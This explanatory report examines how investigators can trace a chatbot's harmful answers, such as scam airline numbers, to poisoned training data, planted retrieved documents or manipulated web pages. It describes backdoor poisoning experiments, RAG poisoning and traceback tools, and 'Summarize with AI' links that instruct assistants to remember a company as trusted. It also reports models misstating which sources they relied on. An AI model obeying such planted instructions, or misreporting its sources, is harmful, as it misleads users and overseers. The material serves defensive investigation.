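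The best-known evidence that planting documents in training data could work is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger.

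With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they didn't need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

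The trigger phrase had no other meaning for the model to unlearn, but a false airline phone number competes with every page that lists the real one. It might face less competition in a data void. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they state that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

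The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant everywhere, either. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught models to answer "Michael" in German. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect shrank once there was so much clean data that many training batches contained no poison. With 1,500, the effect persisted with up to 400,000 clean examples.

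An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for text posted in website comments. They found comments on 3.4% of the crawled web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance of success per page. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try nearly 200,000 pages.

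Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the highest share tested, their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training as an assistant, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the planted text. The smallest model kept more of the effect. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but it suggests that planting a belief may be harder than planting a backdoor.

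As in the Russell & Bromley case, showing that poisoning is feasible doesn't show that it happened. The 250-document result would hold whether the false answer came from poisoning, an ordinary scam page or the model's own invention, so it doesn't favour any of these explanations. It only means that an investigator can't dismiss poisoning as requiring too many documents.

To conclude that training data was poisoned, an investigator would need evidence from the case itself. The investigator would have to find documents that make the harmful claim, show that they predate the model's training cutoff, and show that the model repeats the claim with search turned off. The investigator would also need some sign that the documents' author was writing for AI systems.

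### Tracing an answer to training documents

Training data attribution is the practice of trying to identify the training documents behind a model's output. The simplest method is to search the training data for the same words that appear in the output. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for the institute's OLMo models.

The system looks up phrases in an index that sorts the training text alphabetically from every possible starting point, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and displays up to ten documents for each. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

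A phone number is useful to search for in the training data because a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the exact number appears there beside the airline's name, the model could have learned it in training. If the number doesn't appear in any form, the model didn't copy it from there. But a search can miss a number that is spaced differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in code. When the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens. OLMoTrace also ends a match at a full stop, which may split a web address, so an investigator should query the underlying index directly.

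Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match between an answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from a paraphrase elsewhere, or a chatbot with web access may have retrieved it.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. Retraining the model once for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

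influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's weights, and g(answer) is the same for the answer. H describes the curvature of the model's overall error as the weights change, and corrects for the fact that some directions matter more than others. A high score means that learning the document would have made the answer more likely.

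In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores point to the right documents. They chose facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, removed the sentences that mentioned both names (and some that mentioned only one), and trained a second model without them. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether the scores led back to the sentences with both names. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names for one set of training data, and 26% for the other. With one scoring method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. When tracing a false airline number, this kind of error could produce a list of pages that mention the airline but not the number.

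These were small models, and the team used three common approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". Tests on larger models give little more reason for confidence. *LoRIF* (2026) applied a related method to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and an AI judge gave the top document an average relevance of about 3 out of 5.

The usual tests of these methods can also mislead. Some check whether a method predicts how retrained models will behave, and others check whether it finds documents already known to support a fact. An investigator needs a method that can find such documents, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that success on the first kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the second, partly because retraining gives slightly different results each time. Different methods can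 also identify different data as important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim, so a company that presents a single attribution result should explain why it chose that method and what the others showed.

Few people can use these tools on the chatbots that appear in incident reports, because text matching needs the full training data and influence functions need the weights as well. Outsiders have both for OLMo. Ai2 offers OLMoTrace in its public playground for Olmo 3, as Willison describes, and Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports on two researchers who used influence functions to study where a model's social reasoning came from. For ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, only the developer has the full training data and the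 weights. Liu and colleagues ran their search on a single machine with 40 terabytes of storage, so a large developer would have the hardware to check a reported scam number against its own training data.

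## Tracing a wrong answer to retrieved documents

Retrieved text is easier to test than training data, because an investigator can leave a page out of the context and ask the question again, whereas removing a page from a trained model's weights requires retraining the model. Testing is easiest when the chatbot's operator also owns the document store, as when an airline's chatbot answers from its own help articles, because the operator can read and change every document.

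### The removal test

In a removal test, the investigator takes a retrieved text out of the context, asks the question again, and checks whether the harmful answer goes away. Suppose a customer asks the airline's chatbot how to correct a misspelt name, and the chatbot retrieves three documents. Document A is the airline's contact page, with its real main number. Document B wrongly gives 555-0142 as the number of a name-correction desk. Document C is about baggage. The chatbot answers "555-0142". The table shows the results the removal test would give in this case, and in one where document C also contains the false number.

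| Documents in the context | Answer if only B has the false number | Answer if B and C both have it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| B and C | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| A and C | Main number | 555-0142 |
| A and B | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| A only | Main number | Main number |

In the first case, the false number disappears only when B is removed, so B was the source. In the second, B and C both supply the number, so removing either one alone changes nothing. An investigator who removed one document at a time would rule out both, and might conclude that the model had made the number up.

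*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes between necessary and sufficient passages. A passage is necessary if the model can't give the answer without it, and sufficient if the model can give the answer with that passage and no others. In the second case, B and C are each sufficient and neither is necessary. The investigator can find this out by giving the model B alone and then C alone, or by removing both.

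Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit between such documents. The method considers every order in which the three documents could be added and credits the one that first makes the false number appear. B comes before C in three of the six orders, so B and C get half the credit each and A gets none. An exact calculation needs an answer for every combination of documents, which means 8 answers for three documents but more than a million for 20. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to individual tokens in the context.

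The investigator also has to decide what to do with the gap a removed document leaves. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns AI search, notes that the gap can be closed (which moves later documents forward), neutralised or filled. If the investigator deletes B from the store and lets the chatbot search again, the next-ranked article takes its place, and that may be another copy with the same false number. So removing one page is a different test from removing the page and all its copies.

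The investigator should repeat the question several times, because a model's answers vary. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, start with an answer that matches the supplied text, then ask four times without that text. They count the text as influential if at most one of the four answers still matches, as non-influential if three or four do, and leave it unscored if two do. With only four repeats, this rule will call the text influential 31% of the time even if the model would give the same answer half the time without it. A phone number gives clearer results than a yes-or-no answer, unless the model is prone to inventing that number.

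If the model still gives the false number after you remove every retrieved document, it can produce the number without them. The documents may still have contributed to the original answer, because the number may be in both the model's weights and a document.

### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, automated the search for the responsible documents. ("Retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, is the usual name for giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) Their system, RAGForensics, starts from a user's report of a question and the wrong answer to it, and works as follows:

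1. It fetches the five texts that the chatbot's own retriever ranks highest for the question.
2. It shows a language model each text along with the question and the reported answer, and asks whether the text tries to induce that answer, "regardless of whether it is correct".
3. It removes the texts that the model flags.
4. It fetches the top five from the remaining store and repeats the process until it has found five texts that the model doesn't flag.

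Suppose a fraudster has planted five articles with the false number in the airline's document store. The first search returns four of them and the airline's contact page. RAGForensics removes the four and searches again. This time it gets the fifth planted article, the contact page and three other harmless articles. It removes the fifth, and stops when the next search returns only harmless articles. It can find all five because it judges each text separately. Removing them one at a time would not have changed the answer until the last one was gone.

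Zhang and colleagues tested the system on questions from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, MS-MARCO, which come from Bing searches, and HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one text. They used three attacks, each planting five texts per targeted question. Two planted passages supporting a false answer, and the third planted instructions telling the model what to say. For each attack on each dataset, the team collected 50 questions that the chatbot had answered as the attacker wanted, 450 in all.

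RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts correctly, depending on the attack and dataset. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. The chatbot and the judge both ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now old, but two other models judged the texts about as well.

All 450 errors came from successful attacks, so the accuracy figures show how well RAGForensics finds planted texts when they are present, but not what it does when a genuine document is wrong. Its instructions suggest that it would flag that document too. If the airline once had a name-correction desk on 555-0142 and never updated the article about it, the article would support the reported answer just as a fraudster's would.

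### RAGOrigin

The seven researchers behind RAGForensics then worked with two others to build a second system, RAGOrigin. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which relies less on using a language model to assess each text.

RAGOrigin first narrows the search by ranking the whole store by similarity to the question. It divides the ranking into groups of five texts and gives the chatbot's model one group at a time, stopping when half the groups tried have failed to produce the reported answer. If the first two groups produce the false number and the next two don't, it stops with 20 candidates. This catches planted texts that ranked too low to be retrieved but could cause the same error once the others are removed.

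It then gives each candidate three scores:

- Similarity measures how close the text is to the question, as the retriever calculates it.
- Relevance measures how well a separate, smaller language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- Influence measures how well that smaller model can predict the reported answer from the question and this text alone.

For an answer of n tokens, the influence score is the average log probability:

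influence(text) = (1/n) Σ ln P(tokenⱼ | text, question, earlier answer tokens)

A text that makes every token of the false number 90% likely scores about −0.11, and one that makes every token 1% likely scores about −4.6. Each text is scored alone, so the score measures whether that text is enough by itself to produce the false number. If two documents are each enough, both will score high.

The three scores are on different scales, so RAGOrigin subtracts the average from each, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the mean of the three. It then divides the candidates into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and labels the group with the higher mean score as poisoned. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many texts an attacker planted. But the method always looks for two groups, so it can label some texts as poisoned even when nobody has planted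 any.

The main experiments used nine attacks on five datasets, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts and missed at most 1% of the planted ones. Its accuracy was still between 98% and 100% when the team added ten relevant texts per question to the store after the error. The planted texts were still in the store during that test, and neither system can find a false article there if the operator has already deleted it.

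RAGForensics did much worse on some of these attacks. It missed 79% of the texts planted by an attack called Phantom on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions inside the planted texts misled the model judging them. An operator who uses a language model to examine suspicious documents therefore risks letting those documents influence the model's judgment.

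Phantom differs from a scam-number attack, though, because it aimed to make the chatbot refuse to answer. RAGForensics also failed on the three other attacks that aimed for a refusal. On the five that aimed for a specific false answer, it was still 95% to 99% accurate on the same two datasets.

### Deciding whether there was an attack

Both papers propose a check for errors not caused by an attack. With RAGForensics, the operator removes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. With RAGOrigin, the operator asks the model the question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error came from the model itself. In a test on 100 non-attack errors from each dataset, the RAGOrigin check correctly identified 97%.

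These checks can show whether the answer depended on the documents, but that alone doesn't establish whether someone attacked the system. The table applies the checks to four possible histories of the airline's false number, assuming that the tools flag every document containing the number.

| Where the number was | Flagged texts removed | No documents at all | What the checks conclude | Is that right? |
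|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article planted by a fraudster | Number disappears | Number absent | Attack | Yes |
| The airline's own outdated article | Number disappears | Number absent | Attack | No |
| The model's weights only | Number returns | Number appears | No attack on the store | Yes |
| A planted article and the model's weights | Number returns | Number appears | No attack on the store | No |

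The second row is probably common in ordinary businesses. The 97% result is weak evidence about it, because the datasets' texts came largely from Wikipedia and web pages, and they mostly contained correct answers to the questions where the errors occurred. In a help centre full of old articles, more of the errors would come from the documents, and the check would treat those errors as attacks.

The RAGForensics check also missed some real attacks. After the team removed the flagged texts, the chatbot still gave the attacker's answer to 6% to 12% of the 50 HotpotQA questions, though to none in the other two datasets. Even when the attacker's answer disappeared, the correct one often didn't replace it. The chatbot answered 40% to 56% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO. An investigator should therefore check whether the harmful answer is gone,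 but not expect a correct one to replace it.

When these tools label a text "poisoned", they have found evidence that it supports the wrong answer, but this doesn't show that a fraudster planted it. To establish that, the airline would need to know who added the article and when.

The tools also depend on accurate error reports. A fraudster could report the airline's real phone number as false, and a tracing tool would then identify the airline's own contact page as the source of the error. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person review the findings before anyone deletes a document.

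### Scoring each passage's contribution

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for attacks. Other tools measure how much any passage in the context contributed to an answer, and make no assumption about an attacker. *SCORE* (2026) uses a graded removal test:

contribution of claim c = confidence in the answer with c − confidence in the answer without c

Confidence here is the model's average probability per token. If the model gave the false number with a confidence of 0.90 with document B and 0.05 without it, B's contribution would be 0.85. If C contained the same number, removing B might lower the confidence only to 0.88, a contribution of 0.02. The graded test can therefore detect influence too small to change the answer, but it still underestimates the influence of documents that duplicate each other.

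ContextCite, a widely used method, removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula that predicts each passage's effect on the answer. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing passages one at a time, with less computation. Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of times a tool queries the model. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by up to 30% by using early results to decide which combinations to try next. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search from the responsible passage to the exact characters within it, which would help if someone had altered one phone number in an otherwise accurate article.

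Zhang and colleagues tested two of these tools on their planted texts. ContextCite classified 64% to 76% correctly and AttriBoT 53% to 69%, both far below RAGOrigin. The researchers attribute this to the tools' reliance on a single measure of contribution. Duplication may also have lowered their accuracy, especially AttriBoT's, because each attack planted five texts that supported the same answer.

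Passages that repeat what the model learned in training cause a similar problem. Trinh and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning them on cybersecurity texts, so they knew which passages the second version had been trained on. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two similar tools, and found that the scores changed once the model had learned the content. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the tools' rankings before and after was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The tools also couldn't detect whether a passage's content was already in the weights. A low score for the airline article could therefore mean the chatbot didn't use it, or the chatbot had learned the same false number in training.

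Asking the model what it relied on is simpler but unreliable. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with RAGForensics and found that the chatbot's explanations missed 17% to 33% of the planted passages that supported a false answer. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line stating which supplied information it depended on, then checked these statements with removal tests. When a user had suggested an answer, the statements scored between 0.50 and 0.66 for accuracy, where 0.50 is chance. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also reported relying on 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

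Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B on the results of its own removal tests, which raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86. Until commercial chatbots have comparable training and test results, a chatbot's statement that it "relied on the airline's website" is a lead to check.

### Tracing answers on the live web

Someone investigating an answer from ChatGPT or Google can't delete a page from the company's index. The pages and the index also keep changing, so two answers given a week apart may differ for reasons unrelated to the suspected page.

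Researchers can still publish a page themselves and check whether its content shows up in AI answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, did this on ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. They published 27 articles on an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. Each article contained distinctive names, phrases or figures that the team had not found in earlier AI answers or web searches. If one of these markers later appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from one of the articles.

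Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article about the invented concept. But citing a page and using its content were often different things. The team counted each platform's answers from the day it first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Answers counted | Cited an article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
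| Opinion | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37.1% of its 35 answers but never repeated a marker. An answer can draw on a page without repeating its most distinctive details, so the share of answers containing a marker is a lower limit on the share that used the articles. The gap between citations and markers was much smaller in a follow-up with ten other invented topics, where 32.4% of the answers cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker.

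A scam phone number can also serve as a marker, but it may not identify which page the chatbot read, because fraudsters often put the same number on many pages.

The team also deleted all the articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept throughout that period, and several other platforms kept some citations. The team suggests that cached copies or slow index updates may be the reason. So a chatbot can keep giving out a scam number after the page it came from is taken down. An investigator who repeats the question the day after a takedown and gets the same number can't conclude that the number came from the model's weights.

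The same question can bring up different sources even when the web hasn't changed. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) separated this randomness from changes over time by comparing only runs made within 24 hours of each other. ChatGPT returned at least one citation in only 42.2% of its runs, partly because it often answered questions about definitions without searching. So if a repeated question gets a different answer, the investigator first has to check whether the chatbot searched at all.

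A saved copy of the retrieved pages avoids most of these problems. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions with live web search, and archived every query and page it received. They then switched off the search, replayed the saved conversations up to the final answer, and changed one thing at a time. Software checked that everything else in the context was identical. Selvam and Ghosh changed the order and layout of pages, but an investigator could use the same procedure to remove a page.

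A scam page's high rank is weak evidence that its rank got it into the answer. In the original answers in Selvam and Ghosh's study, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that a search ranked first and 42.8% of those ranked fifth. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped two pages that supported the same fact, the higher position raised a page's chance of citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of questions it did not raise it. Much of the original gap probably arose because search engines put more relevant pages first.

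Replaying a saved context does not always give the same result either. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical contexts, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed. An investigator should therefore replay the saved context several times with the scam page and several times without it, and compare how often the false number appears.

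## Telling manipulation, poisoning and ordinary bad pages apart

Suppose a replay shows that the chatbot took the false number for the airline from a PDF on a university's website. The investigator now knows how the number reached the chatbot, but not why the PDF exists. It may be deliberate poisoning, search manipulation, or an ordinary bad page that nobody promoted or aimed at AI.

The investigator has to infer the purpose from what the author did. A feature is evidence that a page was aimed at AI systems only if it is less common on pages meant for human searchers. Suppose 80% of scam pages written for AI systems use a question-and-answer layout, as do 60% of those written for people. If both purposes seemed equally likely at first, finding that layout raises the chance that the page was aimed at AI systems only from 50% to 57%. An instruction to remember a company "in future conversations"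 might appear on 20% of scam pages written for AI systems and 0.1% of those written for people. Finding one would raise the chance from 50% to 99.5%.

Most of the available evidence is more like the layout than the instruction. Chatbots find pages largely through search engines, so whatever helps a page reach people usually helps it reach AI systems too.

### What each piece of evidence can support

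| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or upload date | If the text is older than AI search, its author wasn't aiming at AI search | A recent date fits every purpose |
| The same template on many hacked sites | An organised effort, not a stray mistake | Whether the target was people or AI systems |
| Links to one operator, such as a shared phone number or hosting account | The pages belong to one campaign | The target, unless the operator's other work reveals it |
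| Text addressed to an AI system | The author had AI in mind | Whether the text changed any answer |
| Text shown only to crawlers | The owner hid it from human visitors | Whether it was meant for a search engine or an AI system |
| Good rankings before AI search existed | The scheme worked without AI | Whether the owner has since added AI as a target |

Hacked sites make dates harder to interpret. A day-old scam PDF may sit on a university domain that is decades old, so the relevant date is when the PDF was uploaded. A page's past ranking is harder to establish than its past content, because an archived copy doesn't show where the page appeared in search results. Complaints from victims can help, such as those about the fake Facebook support line that people were finding through Google in 2017.

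An investigator can check for text shown only to crawlers by requesting the page as an ordinary browser, requesting it again under the name of each crawler, and comparing the copies. Google's AI features share an index with its ordinary search, so text shown only to Google's crawler could be meant for either. Text shown only to a chatbot company's crawler would be much better evidence that the page was targeting AI. Identical copies don't rule out hidden text, because a server can recognise genuine crawlers by their network addresses and show the text only to them.

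A page can be deliberate poisoning even if none of its text is addressed to AI. A scammer who wants a chatbot to repeat a phone number only has to publish the number where the chatbot will find it.

### The airline phone numbers

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported what its researchers believed was the first real-world campaign to manipulate web content so that AI systems would recommend scam airline numbers. When they asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overview returned several fraudulent Emirates numbers, along with booking instructions.

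The researchers also found scam numbers in PDFs and web pages on hacked government and university sites, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews stuffed with airline names and the words "customer care". In some tests the AI systems gave the right contact details but still drew on pages that contained scam numbers.

These observations are good evidence that the model retrieved the numbers. Two airlines don't share a reservations line, and a model is very unlikely to invent the same wrong number for both. The repeated numbers and hacked sites also point to an organised effort. Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, therefore had good grounds for saying that the model wasn't "hallucinating a random phone number".

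The claim that the scammers were targeting AI systems is an inference, based mainly on how they laid out the pages. Gizmodo, quoting Aurascape's technical report, says the pages match the wording of likely questions, use simple question-and-answer or list formats, repeat the brand and number, and sit on trusted domains. Gizmodo notes that scammers targeting Google Search normally plant numbers this way too, but that Aurascape thinks the format sets these pages apart.

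But question-and-answer pages are older than chatbots, and a scammer could write one just to get an answer shown in a drop-down box on Google. Woodard (2025), in *Engine Fault*, examined an inactive scam aimed at users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The scam's page contained FAQPage code, which marks a page as answering a particular question so that Google can show the answer in that box.

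Woodard, an analyst at the security company CYJAX, also found more than 150 fake support pages for 14 airlines, all with the same phone number and a similar structure. One page gave the number nine times. Another included a list modelled on Google's "People Also Search For" feature, which suggests the author had Google's results page in mind. Woodard calls the campaign both search engine poisoning and data poisoning. She found a Reddit user who reported getting the same number from Google's AI when looking for United Airlines, so pages built at least partly for ordinary search seem to have reached an AI answer.

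The history of these scams also weakens the inference. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes PDFs on 14 websites that scammers had probably hacked, including local government and university sites. An AI summary took a false Apple Pay support number from these PDFs. Graphika, which investigates online threats, has tracked that number in near-identical scams since at least November 2016, years before Google added AI summaries to its results. The scheme evidently made money without AI, although its operators may have adapted the newer PDFs for chatbots.

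The campaign Aurascape reported may not have been the first, either. In July 2025, ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* described dozens of PDFs with false contact details on a University of Michigan file-sharing service, and similar files on other university and government sites. ZeroFox, also a security company, concluded that scammers were exploiting AI systems' trust in such domains. It says Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain, but describes no test of this. It calls the techniques "classic SEO poisoning", meaning manipulation of search rankings.

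Gizmodo's reporter asked Perplexity for the Emirates number and couldn't reproduce the false answer. The chatbot warned about conflicting numbers and sent the reporter to the airline's website. This is weak evidence against Aurascape's finding, since Perplexity's system or the search results could have changed after the tests.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that AI systems accurately repeated numbers from an organised search-manipulation campaign. Deliberate poisoning is plausible but unproven. Better evidence of poisoning would be a page that its owner kept rewriting to suit chatbots even though it didn't rank in ordinary search, or messages in which the scammers discussed AI answers.

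### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported a case with much clearer evidence of purpose. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can affect later conversations about other subjects.

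Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. One was an instruction to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". Others inserted whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

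The link on the web page contains an instruction about future conversations. Someone placed it there to change what an AI system says, so this is deliberate poisoning. The AI target is clear without relying on the page's layout, because a search engine has no use for such an instruction and the visitor may never read it. The instruction enters the context as the user's message and may later return as stored memory.

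The companies Microsoft found behind these prompts were all real businesses, not scammers. The prompts were meant to win recommendations, and a claim such as "this blog is a good source on finance" may be true. An investigator who finds deliberate poisoning therefore hasn't necessarily found fraud.

Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts worked. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The 50 prompts don't show how common the practice is, because the researchers searched only links in emails. Aurascape had to infer the purpose behind the harmful answers it found. Microsoft had evidence of the purpose but didn't count the answers that the prompts changed.

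An investigator with access to one user's account could check whether a saved memory contributed to the recommendation. The assistant's settings may show an entry naming the company, and the user's browser history or email may contain a link with the same wording. The link matters because users also save preferences themselves, and the entry alone may not show who wrote it. The investigator can then delete the entry and repeat the question several times. If the assistant recommends the company much less often, the entry was contributing to the recommendation.

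Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website might extend that trust to its comments and forums. If a travel company planted such an instruction and a scammer later posted a fake airline phone number in its forum, the instruction could lead the assistant to repeat that number. Microsoft presents this as a risk and doesn't report a case.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over intent concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the company behind them as TigerWeb, based in Russian-occupied Crimea.

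NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that chatbots repeated false claims spread by a Moscow-based network in 33% of answers. It said it had confirmed that the network was targeting AI models rather than human readers, which others call "LLM grooming". In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and found that only 5% of answers supported disinformation. They argued that data voids explained the result better than grooming.

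| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416, with each chatbot answering each question eight times |
| Question styles | Neutral, leading, and designed to produce misinformation | Neutral |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
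| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests' results are much closer on links than on false claims. The chatbots seem to have found the network's pages at broadly similar rates, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked their questions and scored the answers.

When NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", which makes the false premise easier to reject. But leading questions can't explain the whole gap between the two tests, because four of the ten chatbots still repeated the claim when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov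 battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard doesn't give separate totals for leading and neutral questions, so nobody can compare its results for neutral questions with the later test.

Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers, but to only 13 questions. Asking the same questions repeatedly measures how much the chatbots' answers vary, not how they would respond to other claims. The results also depended heavily on the product, as Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the network, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

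The team ran its test on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then a widely read article had debunked the five claims the team borrowed, so NewsGuard may have helped to fill the data voids it had tested. In a small rerun that the University of Technology Sydney published that November (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checkers.

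#### The case for deliberate seeding

The network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to an estimate NewsGuard cites, but few people read them. Two of its English-language sites average about 1,000 visitors a month each, and its Telegram channels average 43 followers. The articles may therefore be meant for machines. Viginum found that the operators use search optimisation. According to Ridl, a Russia analysis website, Viginum also documented that links to the network were systematically added to Wikipedia articles.

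NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His statement is direct evidence that at least one propagandist wanted to influence AI, but it is weaker evidence of TigerWeb's purpose because NewsGuard doesn't identify him as an operator of the network.

The network launched in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so its founders can't have built it to influence that chatbot, though they could have adopted that aim later. Low readership has other possible explanations, such as a contractor being paid per article. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

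NewsGuard's 33% figure doesn't measure the network's effect, because the network's sites only republish claims that also exist elsewhere. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 of all the answers linked to the network's stories. Some of the difference is because two of the chatbots never cite sources. The others may have taken the claims from Russian state media or from the influencers the network copies.

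Developers have acted on the seeding account anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose makers excluded the network from its training data, citing NewsGuard's figure as one reason. The filter makes sense on either account, because propaganda is poor training material whatever its authors intended, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from retrieving the pages.

#### The case for data voids

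Alyukov and colleagues sorted their questions by how much reliable coverage existed. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced a link to the network. All 34 answers that linked to it were responses to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim.

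NewsGuard's own testing fits this pattern. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively. All except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of question. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a propagandist who floods the web will succeed first where there is least competition. The links would therefore cluster in data voids under either explanation.

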